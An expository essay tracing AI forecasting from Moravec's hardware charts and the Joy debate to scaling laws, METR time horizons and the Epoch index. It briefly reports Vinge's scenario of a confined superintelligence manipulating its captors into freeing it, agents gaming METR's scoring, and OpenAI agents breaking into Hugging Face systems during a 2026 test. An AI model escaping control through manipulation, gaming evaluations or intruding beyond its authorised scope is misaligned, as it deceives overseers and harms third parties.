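In *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge cited *Mind Children* for the hardware trend behind his date. He also described a workshop on building a thinking machine that the maker of the Connection Machine held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would equal the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another suspected that they fell short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, those gaps would close in about 15 and 50 years.

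His case for danger rests on other claims. He argues that machines cleverer than people would design still cleverer ones, at shorter and shorter intervals, until people lost control of events. He also argues that laws could not prevent this, because every advance in automation gives somebody an economic or military advantage, and a ban would only ensure that others made the advance first.

Vinge also argued that nobody could keep such a machine safely locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. For every second the captors have to think, the prisoner has the equivalent of more than eleven days. Over what the prisoner experiences as years, he comes up with "helpful advice" that happens to set him free.

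The price curve does add to this danger, because faster computers would let a mind think faster. If speed doubled every year, a program that thought at human speed when the curve reached brain-equivalent computing would think about a million times faster twenty years later. But Vinge regarded speed alone as the weak kind of superhuman intelligence. He doubted that a dog's mind running for a thousand years would reach any human insight, and he expected machines with qualitatively better minds to matter more.

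Vinge also considered building rules into the machine. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Much of his argument therefore depends on competition being irresistible, and the history of biological weapons, which Joy later cited, is some evidence that it can be resisted. Vinge thought human extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, and he suggested thinking about the different ways people treat animals.

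Bostrom's 1998 paper covers the hardware at length and the danger in one paragraph, in a section on whether people would want superintelligence. Bostrom observed that every step towards it brings large economic rewards, with no natural stopping point. He called it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could give a machine motives that guaranteed it would never harm humans. He expected people to build superintelligence with or without such a guarantee, because some would not mind if machines gradually displaced humans and others would want the profit or the new capabilities too much to stop.

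Between 1998 and 2008 Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper. They describe new supercomputers, a project to simulate brain tissue and the lack of any dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In the last one he explained that he had presented only the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50 per cent. None of the postscripts discusses the danger again. Bostrom could update the hardware figures whenever IBM announced a faster machine, but he had no comparable measure of how well programmers could control a machine's motives.

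### Bill Joy's warning

Joy's article, the cover story of *Wired* in April 2000, brought the charts to a wide public as a warning. He had co-founded Sun, written software for the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and worked on the Java programming language, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology.

Joy said his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and listened to him argue with Searle about whether robots could be conscious. Soon afterwards he read Moravec's *Robot*. In a passage Joy called "a textbook dystopia", Moravec compared humans facing robots with the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which disappeared within a few thousand years after placental mammals arrived from the north. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not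 afford to live. He thought governments could use taxes to postpone this, perhaps for a long while.

#### What the hardware trend contributed

Joy had his own reasons to expect the growth that Kurzweil's curve projected. He had helped design three microprocessor architectures, and until 1999 he thought Moore's law might run into physical limits in about 2010. That summer the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits built from individual molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that progress could continue at the same rate for another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, manufacturers would probably be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec envisioned.

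The figure is consistent with theirs. A millionfold gain in thirty years is twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. A million times the 500 MIPS that Moravec gave for 1998 is five times his estimate for the brain.

This forecast changed how Joy saw his own work. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, because the computers he knew so clearly could not think. With human-level computing power perhaps thirty years away, it occurred to him that he might be making tools for a technology that could replace humans. He knew about dangerous robots from science fiction, and the hardware trend gave him a reason to take seriously the possibility that they could exist in his lifetime.

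#### What supplied the danger

Joy argued that the danger came mainly from self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot, engineered organism or microscopic machine that copies itself can quickly get out of control. He also worried that a small group or even one person could use these technologies to cause destruction on a huge scale. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics to require only knowledge. Companies were developing all three for profit, and he saw no profit in publicising the dangers.

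Of Joy's three dangers, only robotics needs a computer that matches the brain. Someone could engineer a plague without one, or create "gray goo", a term Joy took from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for self-copying molecular machines that consume the living world. Those two dangers could therefore arise even if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was badly wrong, although Joy thought greater computing power would speed up all three. He wrote only briefly about robots, saying that more computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030 and that from there it was "only a small step" to a robot species that made improved copies of itself.

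Joy's experience as a programmer also made him pessimistic. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, and he concluded that people would build intelligent machines and that the machines would not work as planned. Later the same year, Lanier instead cited the poor state of software as a reason to doubt that such machines would arrive on schedule. The two views are hard to combine, because software unreliable enough to worry Joy might also be too unreliable to produce an intelligent robot. Joy did not explain how programmers would solve that problem by 2030.

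Joy cited two estimates of the overall risk. Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even" chance of coming through, and the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent at least. Neither estimate comes from a price curve. Leslie's covers every cause of extinction, and he thought it should be substantially higher if one accepts a statistical argument about how early in human history we are likely to be living.

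#### What Joy wanted done

He rejected both escape into space and defensive shields. Leaving Earth would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. An artificial immune system for the planet could attack what it was meant to protect. That left "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

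Joy's model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The Americans had realised that such weapons were hard to develop but easy for others to copy, so inventing them would arm their enemies. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed. This is a reasonable answer to Vinge's claim that competition defeats every ban, but Joy admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Robotics and genetics had many more commercial uses than biological weapons, and inspectors would need access to private companies on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to adopt an oath like the one doctors take.

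### The reply from Brown and Duguid

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) objected that he had left people out, but they did not dispute his forecast of computing power.

Brown and Duguid recalled that in the 1950s, enthusiasts had promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists had expected an apocalypse. Both groups had overlooked the protesters, regulators and treaties that later slowed the industry to a crawl. Brown and Duguid saw something similar happening to genetic engineering. It had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but by April 2000 Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds and consumers were boycotting producers of modified food.

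They also accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that futurologists treat every later step as trivial once someone has taken the first. Joy's claim that it is a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species is a good example. The complaint also applies to the last steps of Moravec's argument.

The appeal to social controls is their best argument, but nuclear power is a convenient example for it. Accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped turn the public against the industry, and people had time to change course afterwards. Joy argued that with self-replicating technology, the first serious accident might be the last. The two sides disagreed about whether people would get some warning of a technology's dangers while they could still act on it, and neither had evidence about that for AI.

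Brown and Duguid's argument about robots was weaker. They called worries about robots premature because robots could not learn in any significant way. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language and common sense of a five-year-old. This was fair about the machines of 2000, but it could reassure people only until somebody found a good way for machines to learn. Language models have since made at least their claim about language out of date.

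Brown and Duguid finished by thanking Joy. Malthus had warned of mass starvation and H. G. Wells of machines crushing society, and they thought both men had helped to prevent what they predicted by alerting people to it. If they were right, a successful warning will look mistaken afterwards, so nobody can judge a warning simply by checking whether the disaster happened.

### How scientists and institutions responded

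Moravec had not expected much of a response. In his reply to Villa in April 1998, printed in the same peer commentary, he wrote that nobody "outside a small circle of irrelevant goofballs" saw anything coming from AI that compared with the atomic bomb. He added that before the bomb, chemists had received the money because their gas and explosives had mattered in the previous war. In 1993, Vinge had similarly predicted that critics of machine intelligence would have "good press" for some time, since people would find the idea hard to believe until computers were as powerful as brains.

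Joy's article got attention, but no government gave up research on AI. In October 2000 a local newspaper in Princeton was still discussing the "controversial cover story", and Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, asked readers whether the future would look like *Star Trek* or *Terminator*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted Brown and Duguid's reply. Joy had raised the subject at two events of the Aspen Institute, a policy forum, and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences study it alongside its work on arms control.

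#### Stanford, April 2000

Meanwhile, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised a public debate at Stanford University called *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. It took place on 1 April, and several Stanford departments and research centres sponsored it. Hofstadter was responding to Kurzweil's and Moravec's books and their reliance on Moore's law. Both men took part, as did Joy and John Holland, a pioneer of programs that evolve.

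The Foresight Institute's *Controversial spiritual robots debate now online* praised the event as the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. The institute was hardly neutral, since Drexler had founded it to prepare society for nanotechnology. Kevin Kelly, another panellist, insisted on his blog, The Technium, that the question had been serious.

The choice of speakers limited what the debate could settle. Linksvayer (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, pointed out that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. Another member of the same mailing list recalled Hofstadter admitting that he had left out the anti-technology movement, leaving Joy to represent that side alone. The symposium shows that a respected scientist thought the forecasts were worth an afternoon of debate, but it produced no finding that anyone could act on.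 Hofstadter remained uneasy about the books. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he complained that they mixed sound ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that readers could not separate them.

#### The engineers' verdict of 2008

By 2008, many engineers associated the charts with immortality more than with danger. *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the largest professional association for electrical engineers, devoted much of its June issue that year to the singularity. In his introduction, Glenn Zorpette repeated a joke calling it "the rapture of the geeks", a reference to the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven. A Nanowerk notice of the issue (2008) criticized the debate as "too rarely a real argument" and too fixated on avoiding death.

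Several contributors rejected the forecast outright. Nordmann (2008), a philosopher of science, described the singularity in *Singular Simplicity* as the result of taking exponential growth to its logical conclusion. He thought the story was so bold that people forgot to doubt it. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in a coming singularity. He compared it with the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood, and said that processing power was not a magic dust that solved every problem.

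Gordon Moore, whose law forecasters kept invoking, was also a sceptic. An archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, lists him with Holland and Lanier among the prominent people who disputed the idea. Moore told the magazine he thought it unlikely, at least for a long time. He said evolution had given humans more than intellect, including hands that can manipulate things, and he could not see how machines would match that. Moravec also regarded movement and hand-eye coordination as the hardest abilities for machines to match, so the two men disagreed more about how much computing would help than about how hard the problem was.

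These critics mostly addressed whether such machines would arrive soon, or at all. Anyone who thought the machines would not arrive had no need to consider whether they would be dangerous. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, took a middle position in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but he thought this was less likely than technical people commonly supposed and did not excuse neglecting war, poverty or climate change.

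#### The AAAI panel

The AI profession first responded formally through its main learned society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of the field, which met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Horvitz and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, published the panel's interim report that August.

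The panel reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. It wanted researchers to explain to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely. But its members also agreed that more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected results. One can accept that recommendation without predicting when computers will match the brain's computing power, or even believing that machines will ever match people.

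The forecasts got some attention from politicians. In 2007 a study of nanotechnology by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the singularity as a possible development, but the study led to no rule or safety policy for AI.

### People the charts persuaded

In one of the questions for Moravec, Gwern claims that hardly anyone believed Moravec's forecasts until the past few years. This is roughly true of institutions but too strong about individuals. Even Hanson, who criticised the 1998 paper thoroughly, began by saying that it had made him "seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI timescales".

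Shane Legg is the most important convert, because in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which later built AlphaGo. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he had formed his expectations in about 2001 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the world's supply of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use huge amounts of computing and data would therefore become more and more valuable, so researchers would look for them and probably find them.

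This argument connects hardware to ability better than most of what the chart makers offered, because it gives a reason for software to follow hardware and does not depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Legg also used it to estimate a date. At the end of 2009 he wrote on his blog that he thought 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI, with a mean estimate of 2028. His worry about the outcome came separately, from what a very capable machine might do in pursuing its goals. In 2011 he told an interviewer for the web forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

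Eliezer Yudkowsky took even more from the price curve at first. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he used the chart makers' method and got a crossing date of 2021. He then asked what would happen if machines did the research that made computers faster. If people need two years to double computing speed, machines of human ability also need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

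2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which, on paper, speed becomes infinite. The calculation assumes that thinking speed is the only thing that limits research, and leaves out the time needed to build factories and run experiments. By September 1998 he was debating the subject with Vinge himself on the Extropians mailing list, as posts collected from Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) show.

Yudkowsky saw no danger in this at first. He wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two supporters of the idea, to speed it up. In essays published in 2008, he recalled assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. In the few years after founding the institute, he came to believe, for reasons unrelated to the price of computing, that intelligence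 does not guarantee good goals, and the institute turned to making AI safe. By 2021 he had also rejected using brain comparisons to date human-level AI, calling it a trick that never works.

The institute helped connect the circle with industry. The programme of its 2008 Singularity Summit included Vinge, Zorpette, the investor Peter Thiel and Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008*. Rattner's talk was titled "Countdown to Singularity". One audience member concluded in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that people could no longer dismiss the idea as irrelevant, whether or not the singularity ever happened. Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis used the 2010 summit to approach Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors.

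## What the series published since 2018 measure instead

By 2018 researchers had found algorithms of the kind Legg expected, mainly neural networks with many layers. Developers published enough about these networks for outsiders to work out how much computing each had used. Researchers have since measured how fast that computing grew, how much it reduced the networks' errors, and how hard a task the finished systems can do.

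### The computing used to train real systems

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published the first of these series, *AI and compute*, in May 2018. *AI and compute* plots the training compute of well-known AI systems, which is the total computing that developers use to produce a system before anyone uses it. The systems range from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained through self-play in 2017. Over that time the training compute of the largest systems grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. A quantity that doubled every two years would have grown only sevenfold. OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month Moore's law, as the extract in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* shows, but the revision is trivial compared with the gap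 between Moore's law and the growth rate of training compute.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main text of the analysis, explains two ways of estimating a point. When developers had described a network fully, OpenAI counted its arithmetic. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as processing, because the network also has to calculate how to adjust its connections. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so its training compute was

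1,200,000 × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

When the description was incomplete, OpenAI worked from the hardware instead. AlexNet's makers had trained it on two graphics chips for five to six days. Each chip could do 1.58 trillion FLOP/s at most, and OpenAI assumed that it had achieved about a third of that, which gives

2 × 1.58 trillion × 0.33 × 475,000 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

OpenAI aimed to estimate each point to within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a chart that covers a 300,000-fold rise.

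OpenAI's series plotted the computing that AI developers had actually used, whatever it cost. This replaced the first step of the old argument, in which Moravec plotted the computing that $1,000 could buy and had to assume that AI researchers would use it. Better chips accounted for part of the growth in OpenAI's series, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Estimates based on the price curve alone would have been far too low for the computing that went into AI after 2012, just as they had been too high during Moravec's big freeze. OpenAI left out the brain estimate, so its chart gave no date when computers would match the brain.

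In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 with about ten older papers and found a doubling time of roughly two years until 2012. This is hard to reconcile with the big freeze. Doubling every two years for thirty years multiplies computing by more than 30,000. If computers had stayed the same speed, researchers would have had to lengthen a ten-minute run to more than seven months. Moravec may have been describing the typical AI laboratory, whereas OpenAI picked well-known results that used a lot of computing for their time. Hanson had drawn this distinction in 1998. The older points are also accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

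#### Why the chart revealed little about ability

OpenAI described training compute as "one input to AI progress", alongside data and algorithms, which were harder to track. It added that more computing seemed to improve performance predictably in many existing fields. The chart doesn't show performance, so readers could not use it to check this claim. OpenAI also listed influential results that needed little computing. The first transformer used about as much as VGG, an image-recognition network from 2014, and about a twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero.

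Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute soon questioned what the trend implied. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out that training compute was growing 4 to 12 times as fast as computing per dollar. Developers were making up the difference by spending more, and within several years a single experiment would cost more than even Google or Amazon could sustain. Ben Garfinkel argued that the figures should make people less optimistic about AI. If the field's already known achievements since 2012 had required such a huge increase in computing, then added computing improved AI's abilities less than people had supposed, and progress would slow when spending stopped growing.

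His reasoning amounts to a rough equation:

capability = computing × quality of algorithms.

Someone who knows how capable AI systems are, and then learns that they used more computing than expected, has to conclude that their algorithms are worse than expected. One commentator replied that nobody knew the systems' capability with any precision, so it made as much sense to raise the estimate of capability instead. OpenAI's chart could not settle the question, because capability was the only quantity in the equation that it left out.

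Carey returned to the brain estimate to interpret the figures. His proposed milestone was the computing needed to run a human brain for 18 years, since a system with algorithms as good as the brain's might then match an 18-year-old. With Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, that is about 6 × 10^22 operations. AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, had already used more than 10^23. Carey relied on higher brain estimates, which put the milestone some years away.

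The trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, broke soon after OpenAI published it. Lyzhov, who extended the series in 2021, found that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. Had the trend continued, the largest system by then would have used about 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero are therefore almost level on a chart of training compute, although GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write passable prose, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

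A compute series also leaves out algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* measured this by re-running published designs. The training compute needed to match ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, halved every 17 months. In translation, the transformer beat a system from three years earlier with a sixty-first of the training compute, equivalent to a halving every six months. A developer who used the same amount of computing each year would therefore have got steadily better results while their line on a compute chart stayed flat.

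### From computing to prediction error

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how their ability to predict text depends on computing. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

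The loss fell along a power law, which plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant from the fit. The formula assumes that developers choose the best model size for each budget and have enough text. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89,

a fall of about 11 per cent. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−3), or 5 per cent. With ten times the computing, its loss falls to 2.67 and that probability rises to 6.9 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much computing, or about a million times. These are meagre returns, but some of the trends held across more than seven powers of ten. A developer could train a few small models and predict the loss of a far larger one before paying for it.

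In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice based on the 2020 results. According to Kaplan's team, a developer with ten times the computing should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. To test this, they built Chinchilla, a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and trained it on more than four times as much text using about the same amount of computing. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests.

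They also changed the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable connections in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α and β are constants from the fit. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The simple power law has no such minimum, so extending it far enough gives a loss that no model could reach. Kaplan's team had fitted models trained in one way, and a better way of training them changed the result.

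Scaling laws address the fourth step of the old argument, from computing power to ability, with experiments on real systems. Moravec had something comparable only for chess. The RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted under human direction, counts these laws among the inputs that give forecasts some real predictive value. But a chess rating measures what chess programmers want, whereas scaling laws predict a model's average error over all kinds of text, which few people want to lower for its own sake. Nobody can work out from that average how much computing a model needs before it can do algebra or find a fault in a program.

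If a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^20. At 80 per cent accuracy per token, it succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. The success rate rises to 12 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy, 36 per cent at 95 per cent, and 82 per cent at 99 per cent. Prediction can therefore improve smoothly while an ability seems to appear suddenly, and someone who tracks only the loss would not know when to expect it.

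### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports METR's results and explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. An AI agent, a model with tools and a program that lets it work in steps, then tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring and re-score them where necessary.

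METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to human working time. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. For 80 per cent it is h × 4^(−1/β), so if β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

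The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

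METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these values.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

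In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent values by up to about a fifth, so the later rows are somewhat too high. That error is small compared with the growth in the horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR got a doubling time of 131 days when it used only models released since 2023, and 89 days when it used only those released since 2024.

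Some of that acceleration depends on which tasks METR chose. METR had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 on the new one.

#### The top and bottom of the scale

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The method locates a horizon by finding where a model begins to fail, so it needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for the model, and METR was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of these and relied on estimates for the rest.

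Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem at the short end. METR fits its curve by assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI systems crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the headline growth for those two years probably exaggerates their improvement. The growth during 2025, from one hour to about five, was above that range.

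#### No hardware premise

METR plots the horizon against each model's release date. Making the chart doesn't require knowing what chips the models ran on, what their training cost or how powerful a brain is. An observed trend in ability replaces the first four steps of the old argument, much as it did when Russell and Norvig plotted chess ratings by year.

A forecast that extends METR's line still depends on what makes the horizon grow, and rising training compute is very likely one of the causes. If money or electricity ran short, the horizon might grow more slowly, and no one could foresee that from the chart alone because it doesn't measure hardware.

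### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon depends on one organisation's tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, instead combines many benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and researchers run on AI models. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum, and that test questions also leak into training data. A benchmark easy enough to separate the old models is too easy to separate the newest ones.

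Epoch deals with this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a how sharply scores rise with capability. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula in chess, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Two chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings because they have played some of the same people. In the same way, models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark link the two, and Epoch can compare systems that have no test in common.

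The index has no natural unit. If Epoch doubled every C and D and halved every a, the predicted scores would stay the same. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The twenty-point difference is meaningful only relative to other differences on the scale, and does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable.

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. METR examined Anthropic's version during an 11-week study of the company. It found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval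 from 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

The cause of this acceleration matters for any forecast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to the help that Anthropic's researchers got from AI. The writer Ramez Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano traced much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

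A rule of thumb connects the index with the time horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes it as one doubling of the 80% horizon for about every five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would then double every

12 × 5/14 ≈ 4.3 months,

which is close to METR's recent trend. The agreement proves little, because people derived the rule from models that METR had already tested.

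### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Naam's main complaint, published in November 2026, is that readers mistake these charts for a description of work in actual companies. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours. Later estimates that convert index scores into horizons are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

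OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

METR's formula shows how these results fit with Naam's 16 minutes. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are the midpoints of the two ranges, the October figures give a β of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. A curve through two points deserves little weight, and the match with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck. Still, a single set of results can give a horizon of two hours or a quarter of an hour, depending on the reliability required of the agent.

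The human times aren't comparable either. METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, and Naam mentions estimates that someone who knows the work could be up to ten times as fast. METR itself cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. Much of Naam's criticism therefore applies to people who use the chart carelessly.

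His claim that ability on real work is also growing more slowly would be more serious if true, but it is harder to judge. iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates would understate the progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but they are not tasks that anyone needed done.

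METR widened its tests in the same month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when a task called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also asked the models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful.

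METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such ratings have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without a checkable answer to remain difficult to establish. The precise growth rates come from the kinds of work that are easiest to score, which may also be the kinds that developers can most easily train models to do.

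### What the old and new series have in common

None of these series measures harm directly. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so a longer horizon means that agents could do more damage. But finding a weakness in a program takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or break in, and a success rate on assigned tasks doesn't show what an agent will do unprompted. None of the charts records the attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The fifth step of the old argument, from capable machines to danger, still requires other evidence.

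| Series | Quantity plotted | Does it measure real AI systems? | Link to capability | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's and Kurzweil's price-performance curves | Computing per $1,000, by year | No, only computers for sale | Assumed, through an estimate of the brain | Uncertain brain estimate; no data on software or on what AI researchers used |
| Moravec's chess chart | Playing strength, by search depth | Yes | Direct, for one game | Few serious games for the best machines; no route from chess to other abilities |
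| OpenAI's *AI and compute* | Training compute of well-known systems, by year | Yes | Asserted but not plotted | Omits algorithmic progress and data; the trend depended on rising budgets and soon broke |
| Scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann | Prediction error, by training compute, model size and data | Yes | Measured for prediction error only | Fit depends on how developers train; doesn't predict particular abilities |
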